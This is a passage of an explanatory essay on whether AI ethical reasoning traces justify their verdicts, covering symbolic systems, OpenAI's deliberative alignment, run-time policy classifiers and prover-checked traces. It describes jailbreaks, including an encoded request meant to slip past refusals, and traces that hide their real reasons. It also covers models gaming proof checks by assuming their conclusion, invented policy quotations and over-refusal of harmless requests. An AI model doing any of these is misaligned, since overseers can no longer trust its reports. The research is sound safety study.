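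Both sides argue clearly from explicit principles, yet they reach opposite verdicts on the same facts. Anderson and Anderson answer that a formal method can at least show whether people disagree about which features matter, to what degree they are present or how much weight they have. Leaving disputed questions to people, as the Andersons advise, may not be possible, because doing nothing is also a choice, as Hooker and Kim point out. If the care system suspends its action while people deliberate, the resident gets no nurse.

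Getting the facts right can be just as hard. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes a program that must judge whether soldiers may blow up a building. A radar operator reports two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. Later, a drone's view through a window shows two civilians with a car engine, and the program concludes that the soldiers may not destroy the building. Before the drone's report, the program assigned much lower confidence to civilians being inside, and a valid derivation from the radar report could have justified killing them.

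Bringsjord and colleagues answer the objection that they ignore perception by saying that their reasoning begins only after something else has turned sensor data into formulas. They hope other researchers will solve that problem. This division of labour is fair, but it leaves much of the resident's case outside the proof. Judging that a night of severe pain counts as serious harm is part of turning the situation into formulas, which researchers now sometimes use language models to do.

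Bringsjord's group left it to the overseers to decide whether the code is right, so persuading anyone who rejects the code still takes a separate argument. The group admitted that their method is useless if people cannot write a code at all, and advised against deploying robots in life-or-death situations without principles that experts can express in clear English.

### When somebody breaks a rule

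A proof justifies nothing if the logic that produced it is inconsistent. Bringsjord and colleagues describe a problem that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised in 1963. All four of these statements could be true together:

1. Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery.
2. It ought to be that if Jones performs the surgery, he tells the patient he will.
3. If Jones doesn't perform the surgery, he ought not to tell the patient he will.
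4. Jones doesn't perform the surgery.

Standard deontic logic has an axiom that if it ought to be that *s* implies *t*, and *s* ought to be, then *t* ought to be. With this axiom, the first two statements about Jones imply that he ought to tell the patient. The last two imply that he ought not to. Another axiom rules out both obligations holding at once, so the result is a contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned this way could prove any action permissible.

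Such situations are common. In the care home, the nurse ought to come when the system calls, and if she is coming, the system ought to tell the resident to expect her. If she is too busy to come, the system ought not to tell him to expect her. The hospital example avoids the problem because both robots always carry out their obligations. Bringsjord and colleagues recognized that people will not always do so, and said they were working on logics that handle duties that arise when someone breaks another duty.

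Govindarajulu and Bringsjord later used an "ought" operator that ties an obligation to a situation. They say this blocks the standard list of contradictions. Jones can then have a duty to tell the patient in a situation where he operates and a duty not to in a situation where he doesn't, and the two duties don't conflict. This seems a good answer to Chisholm's case, but it means overseers must choose a logic as well as a code, and that choice can affect which actions the system permits.

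### Very small worlds

All of these programs worked in tiny domains. MedEthEx had 18 possible cases, and each hospital robot had one questionable action to consider. The Andersons acknowledged in *Scientific American* that their robot could choose among only a few options. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) later ran the approach on a simulated and a real robot, but still within eldercare. Bringsjord and colleagues had only partly implemented the reasoning for their building scenario by 2021.

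Defenders of these systems had reasons to expect them to grow. Anderson and Anderson expected further cases to refine their principles. In 2006, Bringsjord's group estimated that a realistic application would need no more than about four million formulas, which they thought theorem provers could already handle fast enough, though they acknowledged that more expressive logics tend to be slower. In both approaches, someone must still describe each new situation in the program's vocabulary. EthEl, for example, cannot represent the resident's wish to stay alert for his daughter's visit unless someone changes the scores or adds a feature.

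### What the derivations delivered

Within their narrow domains, these systems met several of the conditions machine ethics had set. The rules determined the verdicts, and an engineer could demonstrate this by changing them. If we delete the nonmaleficence part of the invented rule, the resident's second refusal no longer leads to notification, because the difference of 2 on beneficence is below the required 3. The reason given in the justification therefore affected the verdict.

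People could also check the steps. An auditor can repeat EthEl's subtraction, and a small proof-checking program can confirm each line of a proof, so no one has to trust the system that found it. If the nurse disagrees with a notification, she can look for the premise she rejects, such as the score for autonomy, and ask for a new verdict with that premise changed.

The same scores and the same rule also produce the same verdict every time, because the program doesn't pick words at random. This repeatability applies only after someone has described the case. Another doctor might enter a lower level of harm for the same resident, and EthEl could then wait longer before notifying the nurse.

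## How a language model comes to cite a policy

A language model cites a policy either because its developer trained it on examples that cite one or because somebody put the policy in its prompt, the text it receives before it starts writing. Developers used written policies in training before models learned to cite them. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes two such methods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a model criticize and revise its own answers using a list of principles called a constitution. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, penalized GPT-4 during training for breaking written rules. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), methods like these use the policy only to generate training labels, so the model never learns the text and has to infer the rules from examples.

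### Deliberative alignment

In December 2024, OpenAI published a method that put the policy into the model's own reasoning. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, applied it to the o-series, OpenAI's reasoning models at the time. They had noticed that these models could often work out how to answer a risky request if they had the safety policies in front of them. But including every policy in every prompt would have been slow, and the detailed versions, at 5,000 to 10,000 tokens each, would not all have fit. The team trained the model to recall them instead, in four steps:

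1. The team started with a reasoning model that had no safety training. They gave it a conversation from a known category, such as self-harm or illicit behaviour, together with the policy for that category. The instructions told it to cite the relevant excerpts in its analysis and keep the analysis out of its answer.
2. A second model, the judge, scored each result against the policy several times. The team used the lowest score, because any single reading might miss a problem, and kept only the examples that scored well.
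3. The team removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the original model on the examples, which means adjusting its numbers to make the example traces and answers more probable. Since the policy was no longer in the prompt, the model had to learn to recall it.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model responded to further requests, the judge scored the answers, and training made high-scoring responses more likely.

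If a developer did this with the care home's policy, the model would later receive only the doctor's note and the resident's reply, and would write the rule about serious harm from memory.

The judge doesn't see the same things throughout:

| Stage | What the judge sees | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Policy, request, trace and answer | The judge rates the trace's quality, which helps decide whether it becomes an example |
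| Fine-tuning | No judge takes part | The model learns to reproduce the trace directly |
| Reinforcement learning | Policy, request and answer | No score for the trace itself |

For some requests, the judge also received a label, such as "refuse", presented as another AI's opinion. These labels came from people and models, so the approved answer did not always come from the policy alone.

Guan and colleagues hid the trace during reinforcement learning to reduce the risk of encouraging deceptive traces. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines now recommend this more widely, advising developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

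### What a reward for the answer does to the trace

Hiding the trace doesn't leave it untouched. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, write out a common form of the update. Leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its earlier version, it is

change in *θ* = *α* (*r* − *r̄*) ∇ log *π*(*R*, *y* | *x*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's numbers, *α* is the step size, *r* is the reward, *r̄* is a running average of past rewards, and *π*(*R*, *y* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes trace *R* and answer *y* in response to request *x*. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which to change the numbers to make that output more probable. The logarithm splits into two parts:

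log *π*(*R*, *y* | *x*) = log *π*(*R* | *x*) + log *π*(*y* | *x*, *R*)

The first part concerns the trace alone, so a good answer also makes the trace before it more likely.

Suppose a model answers in two training runs that the nurse should be notified. One trace relies on the doctor's warning and the other on the resident's age. A judge that sees only the answers gives both a reward of 1. If the running average is 0.5, both updates are multiplied by the same factor of 0.5, and training reinforces the bad reason along with the good one.

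A judge with access to the traces could give the second one a lower score. The model might then stop basing its decision on age, or keep doing so and stop mentioning it. Either change would earn the reward, but the second change would produce the deceptive trace that the team wanted to avoid. OpenAI chose to accept some bad reasons in the traces so that people would be more likely to see them.

### A published trace

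In one of OpenAI's sample traces, the model responds to a request written in a simple cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. The user wants an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website so that the police can't find them, and tells the model to complete the request without printing the decoded message.

The model decodes the message letter by letter and restates it in English. It then writes "Let's check the policy". It notes that running such a site may be legal but that avoiding the police suggests something illegal, and it classifies the message as a request for help with wrongdoing. It returns to the instruction to complete the request, concludes that the user probably encoded the message to get around the policy, and decides to refuse. The answer is a one-sentence apology without a reason. OpenAI's style guidelines for refusals allow only a brief apology and a brief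 statement that the model can't help.

The trace resembles a derivation, with facts, a rule, a classification and a verdict. But the policy was not in the prompt, so the model "checked" it by producing text about it from memory. OpenAI cut parts of the trace before publishing it, including whatever came right after the sentence about checking. In another sample, about translating a sentence that mentions a prohibited sexual act, the model puts supposed policy text in quotation marks. One quotation begins with "Allowed content" but then states a ban. The model may have garbled the wording, and readers cannot check this from the trace alone.

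### What the 2024 results establish

The method attracted attention because of results from models that OpenAI has since replaced. Guan and colleagues compared o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that didn't write a trace before answering. They tested both models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Against the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques, GPT-4o had a safety score of 0.37 and o1 scored 0.88. o1 also answered 93% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests, such as how to "terminate" a computer process, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. On adherence to the guidelines for responding to people at risk of self-harm, GPT-4o scored 0.04 and o1 scored 0.92, though OpenAI had rewritten those guidelines after training GPT-4o.

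The two models differ in many ways, so the team's experiments on variants of a smaller model, o1-mini, are better evidence about the method. Using safety examples in only fine-tuning or only reinforcement learning gave intermediate results, and using them in both worked better. A model with no safety training but with summaries of all the policies in its prompt often did worse than one given safety examples only in fine-tuning.

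The team also measured how often traces referred to the right policy. They extracted passages containing words such as "policy" or "allowed" and asked another model which policy category each passage referred to. When the right response was a refusal, the trained model's trace referred to the correct category 75% of the time, compared with 27% for a model without safety training. When the right response was a careful partial answer, the figures were 91% and 21%. The measure is lenient because "illegal content is not allowed, so I will refuse" counts as a reference to the policy on illicit behaviour. It also doesn't test whether the reference affected the answer.

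Guan and colleagues say their results suggest that reasoning can train models to be "right for the right reasons", which is also what the Andersons wanted from a machine. Every fine-tuning example contains a request, a trace that cites a policy, and an approved answer. A model can learn to reproduce these by using the cited policy to work out the answer. But it can also learn which answers go with which requests and, separately, what kind of policy discussion comes before them. A model that learned either way would satisfy the judge and score well on the retrieval test.

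Some evidence suggests that the trace helps the model resist jailbreaks. On the jailbreak test, o1 did better when the team let it reason for longer. A version of o1-mini with no encoded requests in its safety training still scored 0.97 on encoded jailbreaks, compared with 0.65 for the model without safety training. A model probably has to decode these requests in some way to refuse them, and the published trace shows the decoding. But a trace can help by decoding a message even if the sentence about the policy has no effect. Researchers need separate experiments to find out whether the cited rule determined the model's response.

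The gap is wider when one model learns from another's traces. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes training in which a stronger model, with the policy in its prompt, writes traces and answers for a weaker model to reproduce. The weaker model learns to give the stronger model's reasons, whether or not it can reason the same way.

### A policy supplied at run time

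A developer can give a model a policy with each case instead of training the model on it beforehand. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that work this way, which anyone can download and run. Each takes a policy and a piece of content, such as a forum post, and returns a verdict and its reasoning. A game forum could use one to find posts about cheating, and change the policy later without retraining the model.

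Machines can now work from rules in plain English, which they could not do when Bringsjord's group identified this obstacle in 2006. But translating an ethical code into formulas produced something people could inspect. A language model works out what "serious harm" covers partly in its reasoning trace and partly in a computation that nobody can check line by line.

OpenAI made the two models by fine-tuning gpt-oss, its open models. The approach came from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI had trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. OpenAI says this taught the tool to reason about how the policy leads to its judgement. The reward it describes was for the judgement, so the reasoning had to help the tool match the experts, or at least not stop it from doing so.

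The models make mistakes when applying policies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to classify a text correctly under several policies at once. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did so 46.3% of the time, Safety Reasoner 52.2%, and gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, 43.2%. One mistake makes the whole item wrong, so a model that was right about each of five policies 86% of the time, independently, would score only about 47%.

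OpenAI also warns that the traces can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. OpenAI had not directly optimized the traces during training. A developer who wrote the policy can at least catch an invented rule by comparing the trace with the policy text. Catching one is harder when the model recites a policy from memory.

OpenAI lists as a limitation of gpt-oss-safeguard that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still classify content more accurately. Such classifiers never see the policy. A machine can therefore conform closely to a policy without having any representation of its text, so correct verdicts alone don't prove that it used the policy. If we attached a second program that wrote a plausible policy-based argument for each of the classifier's verdicts, the result would look much like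 the output of a model that reasons from the policy.

Supplying the policy at run time makes it easier to test whether its wording affects the verdict. The care home can change "serious harm" to "any harm" and run the same case again. An engineer can do much the same with EthEl's rule.

### Cases as well as rules

Jin and colleagues suspected that detailed rules make models rigid. In their example, an instructor wants students to attack a simple website that the class hosts. A model with a rule against helping with cyberattacks would probably refuse, although the exercise is harmless. Courts partly rely on precedents in such situations, because precedents show how a general statute applied to particular facts. The team therefore tried giving models short rules with illustrative cases.

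They first changed only the prompt and tested three openly available models with an automated attack that rewrites harmful requests to get around refusals. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No policy | Long rules | Short rules with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44.4 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 33.6 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Deepthought-8B | 84.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 |

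The long rules helped only Deepthought-8B, the only model built as a reasoning model. The two LLaMA models became easier to attack when they had to reason from the rules and cite them. The instructions clearly changed what these models did, but in the opposite direction to what the rules prescribed. So even proof that a policy affected a verdict would not show that the model had followed the policy.

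Cases did better than long rules in every row, but the two prompts also differed in length and detail, so the improvement may not be due to the cases alone. The models are also small by current standards.

Jin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on 500 harmful requests. The model lost a point for complying, got nothing for refusing without reasoning, and gained a point for refusing with reasoning of any kind. They considered using a judge to check whether the reasoning matched the actual hazard, but decided against it because the reasoning behind correct refusals generally did match. Successful attacks fell from 44.4% to 20.4% on LLaMA-3-8B and from 84.0% to 76.2% on Deepthought-8B. The share of harmless requests that LLaMA-3-8B answered rose slightly, from 88.0% to 89.1%.

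In principle, a refusal that followed a sentence about the weather would have earned the full reward, because the training rewarded the model for giving a reason whether or not it was the right one. The team observed no such refusals, which is reassuring about the quality of the reasons. But GenEth could trace each clause of its principle to a particular case, whereas someone refused by one of these models would have no particular case to challenge.

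### Reasons instead of rules, and current models

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude gives the model reasons for behaving in certain ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes it as a document of values that guides training and is meant to help the model understand why Anthropic wants a given behaviour. Anthropic says this approach makes its models more resistant to attack. OpenAI's researchers rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic conversations, and their model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. According to The Decoder, nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

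Including the reasons for a rule could help with the resident who would rather be in pain than drowsy when his daughter visits. The care home's rule still requires the system to notify a nurse because serious harm is likely. Suppose the policy also included the reason for the rule, which is that residents often underestimate how bad the pain will be. This resident has already discussed it with his doctor, so the reason may not apply to him, and a model could include this in its trace. But this makes the trace harder to check. A nurse can judge fairly easily whether a rule's condition holds, whereas two models could weigh the same reasons differently and both cite the document correctly.

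OpenAI has continued to teach its policies through reasoning. In October 2025, it said that its main reasoning models learned safety policies by deliberative alignment. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the flagship model OpenAI released in September, says that reasoning allows its models to follow specific guidelines and policies. OpenAI taught Astra to understand the Model Spec, its document on how models should behave, by having it work through many varied examples of how the principles apply. The stated aim is judgement that carries over to new situations, so OpenAI too now combines written principles with cases.

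Astra also gets one policy at run time, on when to ask for the user's approval, for example before making a purchase. OpenAI tested the policy on office tasks designed to elicit mistakes such as unauthorized payments or leaks of private data. Adding the policy reduced the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The written policy clearly changed Sol's behavior, but Astra may have learned most of the policy's content in training. If so, it would behave much the same whether or not it had the text to cite.

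## Whether the verdict follows from the policy cited

A trace that cites a policy contains an argument, whatever caused the model's decision, and anyone who has the policy and the facts can check whether the conclusion follows. Bringsjord's group stressed this condition most.

### One trace, line by line

The care home's policy is to respect a competent resident's refusal but notify a nurse if missing the dose is likely to cause serious harm. The resident has just ignored his second reminder. Here is an invented trace of the kind a model might write:

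1. The policy is to respect a competent resident's refusal unless serious harm is likely.
2. The resident is competent and has refused his medicine.
3. His doctor expects him to be in a lot of pain soon.
4. That is serious harm.
5. He may have his own reasons for waiting, but safety comes first.
6. So the system should notify the nurse.

Line 1 gives the rule, and lines 2 and 3 give the facts. Line 4 classifies the facts under the rule, line 5 deals with a possible exception, and line 6 gives the verdict. The trace reads well, and a busy nurse might accept it. But a proof checker accepts a line only if a stated rule licenses it, so it would reject most of the trace.

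The actual policy requires the system to notify a nurse when serious harm is likely, and the verdict depends on that requirement. The misquoted version, with "unless", omits the requirement and specifies only when the home may stop deferring to the resident, so the verdict does not follow from that version.

Line 2 treats ignoring a robot as refusing, which needs its own premise, and nothing in the trace supports the claim that the man is competent. Line 4 also needs a premise, because the policy doesn't define "serious harm". Line 5 relies on a priority that isn't in the policy. If the man has a good reason for waiting, that invented priority determines the verdict.

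We can repair the argument by restoring the rule and adding the missing step. Leaving competence aside, and writing *a* for the resident, it becomes:

- Rule: ∀*r* (Refuses(*r*) ∧ HarmLikely(*r*) → Notify(*r*))
- Facts: Refuses(*a*), PainLikely(*a*)
- Added premise: ∀*r* (PainLikely(*r*) → HarmLikely(*r*))
- Verdict: Notify(*a*)

The verdict now follows in two short steps. But it depends mainly on the added premise, which someone who thinks a night of pain is bearable will reject. Any argument becomes valid if we add enough premises. The crudest is "if all of the above is true, notify the nurse", which would complete any trace that ended with a call to the nurse. So we learn little from an argument's validity until we also see which premises it needed.

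A trace can also be a good argument for an answer the model doesn't give. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists this "think–answer mismatch" among the known failures of reasoning models. In the care home, the trace would end with the conclusion that the nurse should know, but the system would then accept the refusal.

### Grading moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested moral reasoning in traces against expert criteria instead of formal validity. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas the model advises a person, and in others it has to act itself. Each criterion names one thing that a good analysis should include or avoid, with a weight from −3 to +3. A judge model then read traces for 500 of the dilemmas and decided which criteria each trace met.

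Averaged over 14 models, the traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful recommendations, 52.7% of those about identifying the relevant considerations, and 47.9% of those about "logical process", the lowest of the five categories. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for logical process, which doesn't match its own scores for the individual models.) The logical process criteria require a trace to explain how considerations interact and how to trade them off. The unsupported assertion in line 5 that safety comes first would fail them, but a trace could do well on them and still misquote the policy.

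The scores have other problems as measures of traces. For closed models, the judge mostly read generated summaries, which may partly explain why Google's Gemini models scored only 27% to 33% on logical process. Longer traces also have more chances to meet a criterion. And the criteria deliberately favour no verdict. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55. That suits open dilemmas, but a care home with a policy also wants to know which verdict the policy supports. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) sorted traces on more than 600 trolley problems by whether the reasons concerned consequences or duties. Their aim was to identify the kind of reason, not to test how well it supports the answer.

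Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the low scores are misleading. The philosophers had written lists of criteria while the models had written open-ended answers, so Zhu and Lazar had the models write lists too. Lists by three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of what was in the philosophers' lists, while the same models' open-ended answers scored 68.2% to 71.9%. Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific or combined several demands. They had GPT-5.4 propose more general wording and Gemini 3.1 Pro review it, which changed 44% of the criteria. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

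Some of that rise is unsurprising, since a more general criterion is easier to meet, and a model decided which criteria were too narrow. But Zhu and Lazar make a fair case that the wording of the criteria had lowered the original scores. Their first result is harder to interpret. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81.2% of the human lists, although its open-ended answers scored only 54.4%. Listing the considerations that bear on a dilemma seems to be the easy part. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't test for fallacies or for whether a recommendation fits the reasoning before it.

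### Handing the argument to a prover

Some researchers do test validity, by having a language model translate its argument into logic so that a separate program can try to prove the conclusion. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, built an early version for ethics. Given a statement such as "I crushed the frog", the system has to explain which moral principle the action violates:

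1. GPT-3.5 writes an explanation and names a principle.
2. It translates the explanation into Prolog, a programming language based on logic.
3. A solver starts from each possible violation and works backwards, looking for facts that would prove it.
4. If the solver proves the violation that the model named, the explanation counts as valid. If not, the model adds missing premises, reconsiders the principle and tries again.

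Ordinary chain-of-thought explanations were valid for 22.9% of 166 easier statements and 10.3% of 145 harder ones. After three rounds of repair, the system's explanations were valid for 65.1% and 55.2%, respectively. Its verdicts improved much less, with accuracy at naming the right violation rising from 0.545 to 0.576 on the easier statements.

The solver could also treat two terms as the same if they were similar enough according to statistics about word use. In the frog example, it went from crushing to "pushing force", then matched "pushing force" to "physical harm" with a similarity of 0.823. But pushing force doesn't always cause harm, as when someone pushes a door open. In the care home example, a solver like this might match "discomfort" to "serious harm", and the output would still look like a proof.

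Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, check a trace one step at a time. A language model translates step *i* into a formula *F*ᵢ, and a solver compares it with *K*, everything established so far. There are three possibilities:

- *K* ⊨ *F*ᵢ: the step follows, and the checker accepts it.
- *K* ⊨ ¬*F*ᵢ: the step contradicts what came before, and the checker reports an error.
- Neither: the language model looks for a premise *P*, in the source document or in common sense, such that *K* and *P* together imply *F*ᵢ. If it can't find one, the checker reports the step as ungrounded.

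This procedure can distinguish a harmless misquotation from a harmful one. In the team's example, a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent, but the trace misstates the limit as 18 or younger. The checker accepts the step because the narrower rule follows from the real one. It should reject a trace that gave the limit as 25, because that rule would not follow.

The team tested the method on tax law questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 80.0% of them correctly, but only 15.2% of its traces passed. That fell to 0.6% when the checker could not add premises, so almost every trace that had passed left something out, as line 4 of the invented trace did. A trace that fails isn't necessarily a bad argument, since the checker also rejects steps it can't translate, but unsupported steps were the most common problem. When the team showed the model its errors and let it revise,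 25.2% of the traces passed, and the share of correct answers barely changed, at 81.4%.

Feng and colleagues also come close to measuring whether traces cite rules accurately. In the tax cases, a judge model found that the source text supported 93.5% of the premises attributed to it. But the checker had supplied those premises to support the trace, so the figure reflects how accurately the checker read the law more than how accurately the trace cited it. The source text was also available for comparison, unlike a policy that a model recites from memory.

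### Does translation bring the problem back?

A prover guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the formulas it receives. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models exploit this. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to solve in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In one arrangement, the model first translated the problem into Lean and then had to prove the conclusion without changing the translation.

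GPT-5 added premises anyway in 107 cases. The team analysed 105 of these, and in 59 the new premise was the conclusion itself. In the care home, this would mean listing "the system ought to notify the nurse" among the facts and then proving that same statement. Lean accepts such a proof because it is valid.

An engineer can catch added premises by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises, but it sometimes mistranslated the original ones. The two stages then agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. In another part of the study, it changed "a design by Max" to a design that Max adores. Its trace mentioned the substitution, but the judge model used to detect such errors did not flag it.

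The models did better when they handled the translation and the proof in one go than when the translation was fixed in advance, though fixing it in advance sounds like the safer design. Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating when the stages were combined, even after hinting to the models that a literal translation might not be enough. With a free choice of answer, the models often reported that they couldn't settle a problem, and when they committed to true or false they were right 94% to 98% of the time. That accuracy fell to between 70% and 91% when the two stages were separated.

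Clark and Katz conclude in *FOL-Proof* (2026) that hybrids move the potential for error to the translation instead of removing it. Even honest translation is difficult, because many sentences have more than one legitimate reading. In audits they cite, up to 48% of sentences did. If the care home had a rule that a nurse must see every resident who refuses a dose, it could mean that one particular nurse must see them all, or that any nurse may see each one.

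Their program uses a hand-built grammar of English, without a language model, to work out a sentence's possible readings. A solver then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. The program abstains if it can't complete the search, and the answers it does give are nearly always correct on the team's benchmarks. But it works only with a simple logic that has no symbol for "ought". And even if it confirmed that a model had translated "serious harm" into a symbol for serious harm, that wouldn't show that the resident's pain counts as serious harm.

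*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about when a hybrid is worthwhile. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each written policy into a logic program once. For each new case, a second model extracted the facts without seeing the full policy, and a solver applied the rules. The table compares this method with putting the policy in the prompt, using gpt-oss-120b in both versions.

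| Task | Correct with the policy in the prompt | Correct with the policy as logic |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38% | 100% |
| Income tax | 7% | 31% |
| Basketball salary rules | 25% | 48% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 96% |

The prompt-only answers on airline fees averaged 63 tokens, so a model that wrote out a long trace might have done better. On income tax, all four models tested scored 31% with the logic program, which suggests that the translated policy they shared caused the errors.

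Using logic made almost no difference on the workplace conduct task, where the model had to classify situations as safe or unsafe. Nair and colleagues explain that when a policy depends on subjective criteria, the extraction step "must make the judgment call", so the model has already decided before the solver receives the facts. Some of the care home's policy is subjective. A solver could apply a rule about how many hours may pass between doses, but it would depend on the model's judgement for "serious harm".

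### Was ethical reasoning ever deductive?

Perhaps proof is the wrong standard for a trace. Judges and doctors apply rules whose exceptions nobody can list in advance, and their conclusions hold unless something defeats them. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. If ethics and law have always worked this way, a trace need only be an argument that is open to criticism and withstands it.

This reply is a strong one. Symbolic reasoners left people to interpret open terms, whereas a language model can read the doctor's note and give a reason why this man's pain is serious. The workplace results suggest that models' judgements of this kind often match the expected answers, at least when the rules are simple. Applying rules too literally also causes mistakes. Jin and colleagues found that long safety rules made models refuse more harmless requests. They suggest that the rules draw attention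 to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. A trace that applied a rule about violence because of that word would be wrong, even if its steps looked orderly.

But defeasible reasoning has a structure that people can check. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) gives the example of a patient who refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a fever. His refusal would normally be a reason not to treat him, and the benefit is a reason to treat him. Here his confusion undercuts the refusal, because he isn't competent to make an autonomous decision. The reason to treat him remains without having to outweigh the refusal, and someone who disagrees knows to dispute his competence.

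Farjami and colleagues had models write and revise explanations for 103 such cases, many of them from bioethics, while a theorem prover checked them. With up to three revisions, GPT-4o produced verified explanations for 80 of the cases (77.67%) using standard deontic logic. Engineers have reason to distrust that logic because it runs into a contradiction over Chisholm's surgeon. Logics designed to handle broken duties did less well, partly because the models made more errors when writing in them.

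Programs can also represent exceptions directly. The kind of logic that Nair and colleagues use could express the care home's policy, with an exception for residents who have already made an informed choice, in two rules:

- notify(*r*) ← refuses(*r*), harm_likely(*r*), not prior_choice(*r*)
- accept(*r*) ← refuses(*r*), not notify(*r*)

The arrow means "if", and "not" means that the program can't establish the claim. Given only the refusal and the doctor's warning, the program notifies the nurse. If someone adds that the resident told his doctor he would rather be in pain than drowsy for his daughter's visit, the program withdraws that conclusion and accepts the refusal. In ordinary deduction, adding a fact never removes a conclusion. The drawback is that whoever wrote the rules had to anticipate prior choices. A language model might take the conversation in the resident's file into account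 without a rule about it, though it might also miss it or invent an exception that suits the other verdict.

Even if a trace doesn't have to prove its verdict, we still need to decide how strong its argument must be. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) proposes scoring each claim from 0 to 1 for how reliably it follows from the claims before it. This allows for uncertain premises and distinguishes claims that don't follow from claims that are false. A low score for line 4 would show the nurse that the step is weak, but not why. *interwhen* (2026), a system for checking reasoning as a model produces it, counts a trace as compliant if no part of it violates any rule in the policy. This can catch forbidden steps, but a trace containing only "the nurse should know" would probably pass because it breaks no rule, even though it gives no argument.

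A reasonable defeasible standard would require the trace to state the rule correctly, say how the facts fall under it, and give a reason for setting aside any exception that the file suggests. The verdict should then follow unless someone produces a new consideration. By this standard, line 4 of the invented trace is acceptable as a judgement that the nurse can dispute, although it would be better with a reason. Lines 1 and 5 still fail, because line 1 misquotes the policy and line 5 relies on "safety comes first", a rule that the care home never adopted.

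## Whether the cited reason is the one that decided the case

A trace can quote the policy correctly, explain why the resident's pain counts as serious harm, and address every exception in his file without having influenced the decision to call the nurse. The Andersons wanted a machine to cite the principle it had used. An engineer can check this in EthEl by editing its rule and seeing whether its decision changes. A language model has no such rule to edit, so researchers have devised experiments to test whether the reasons in a trace caused the answer.

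### What a faithful trace has to do

Barez and colleagues list four properties that together make a trace a faithful explanation. A policy-citing trace can lack any of them:

- Causal relevance: each step affects the answer. A step fails if someone could replace it with its negation and get the same answer. The line quoting the rule about serious harm is irrelevant in this sense if the system would have called the nurse even with the rule reversed.
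- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else. Suppose the resident's file contains a manager's note that his family likes to hear about every missed dose. If the note decided the case and the trace argues from the policy, the verdict doesn't depend on the argument.
- Completeness: the trace includes every cause that was critical. It fails if the doctor's warning and the resident's age both mattered and it mentions only the warning. It doesn't have to report every internal calculation.
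- Soundness: the reasoning itself is good. A trace that misquotes the policy fails.

Barez and colleagues call the four properties jointly necessary, which doesn't quite fit their view that an accurate report of bad reasoning can be faithful. We can set soundness aside here, because the Andersons' condition concerns only what the model relied on.

### How researchers test it

The simplest experiment changes something in the case that the trace doesn't mention. If researchers suspect that age matters, they can run the 91-year-old's file 100 times, then change his age to 60 and run it 100 more times. If the system calls the nurse in 80 of the first runs and 50 of the second, age affects the verdict, and traces that never mention it are incomplete. But many of the 80 calls would have happened at 60 as well, and the experiment can't identify which ones because it measures only a tendency across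 runs. It also detects only influences that somebody thought to vary.

Researchers can also stop the model partway, delete or reverse a step in the trace, and let it continue from the altered text. If "that is serious harm" becomes "that is not serious harm" and the system still calls the nurse, the step had little effect. In an example from Barez and colleagues, someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still gives 12 as the square root of 144.

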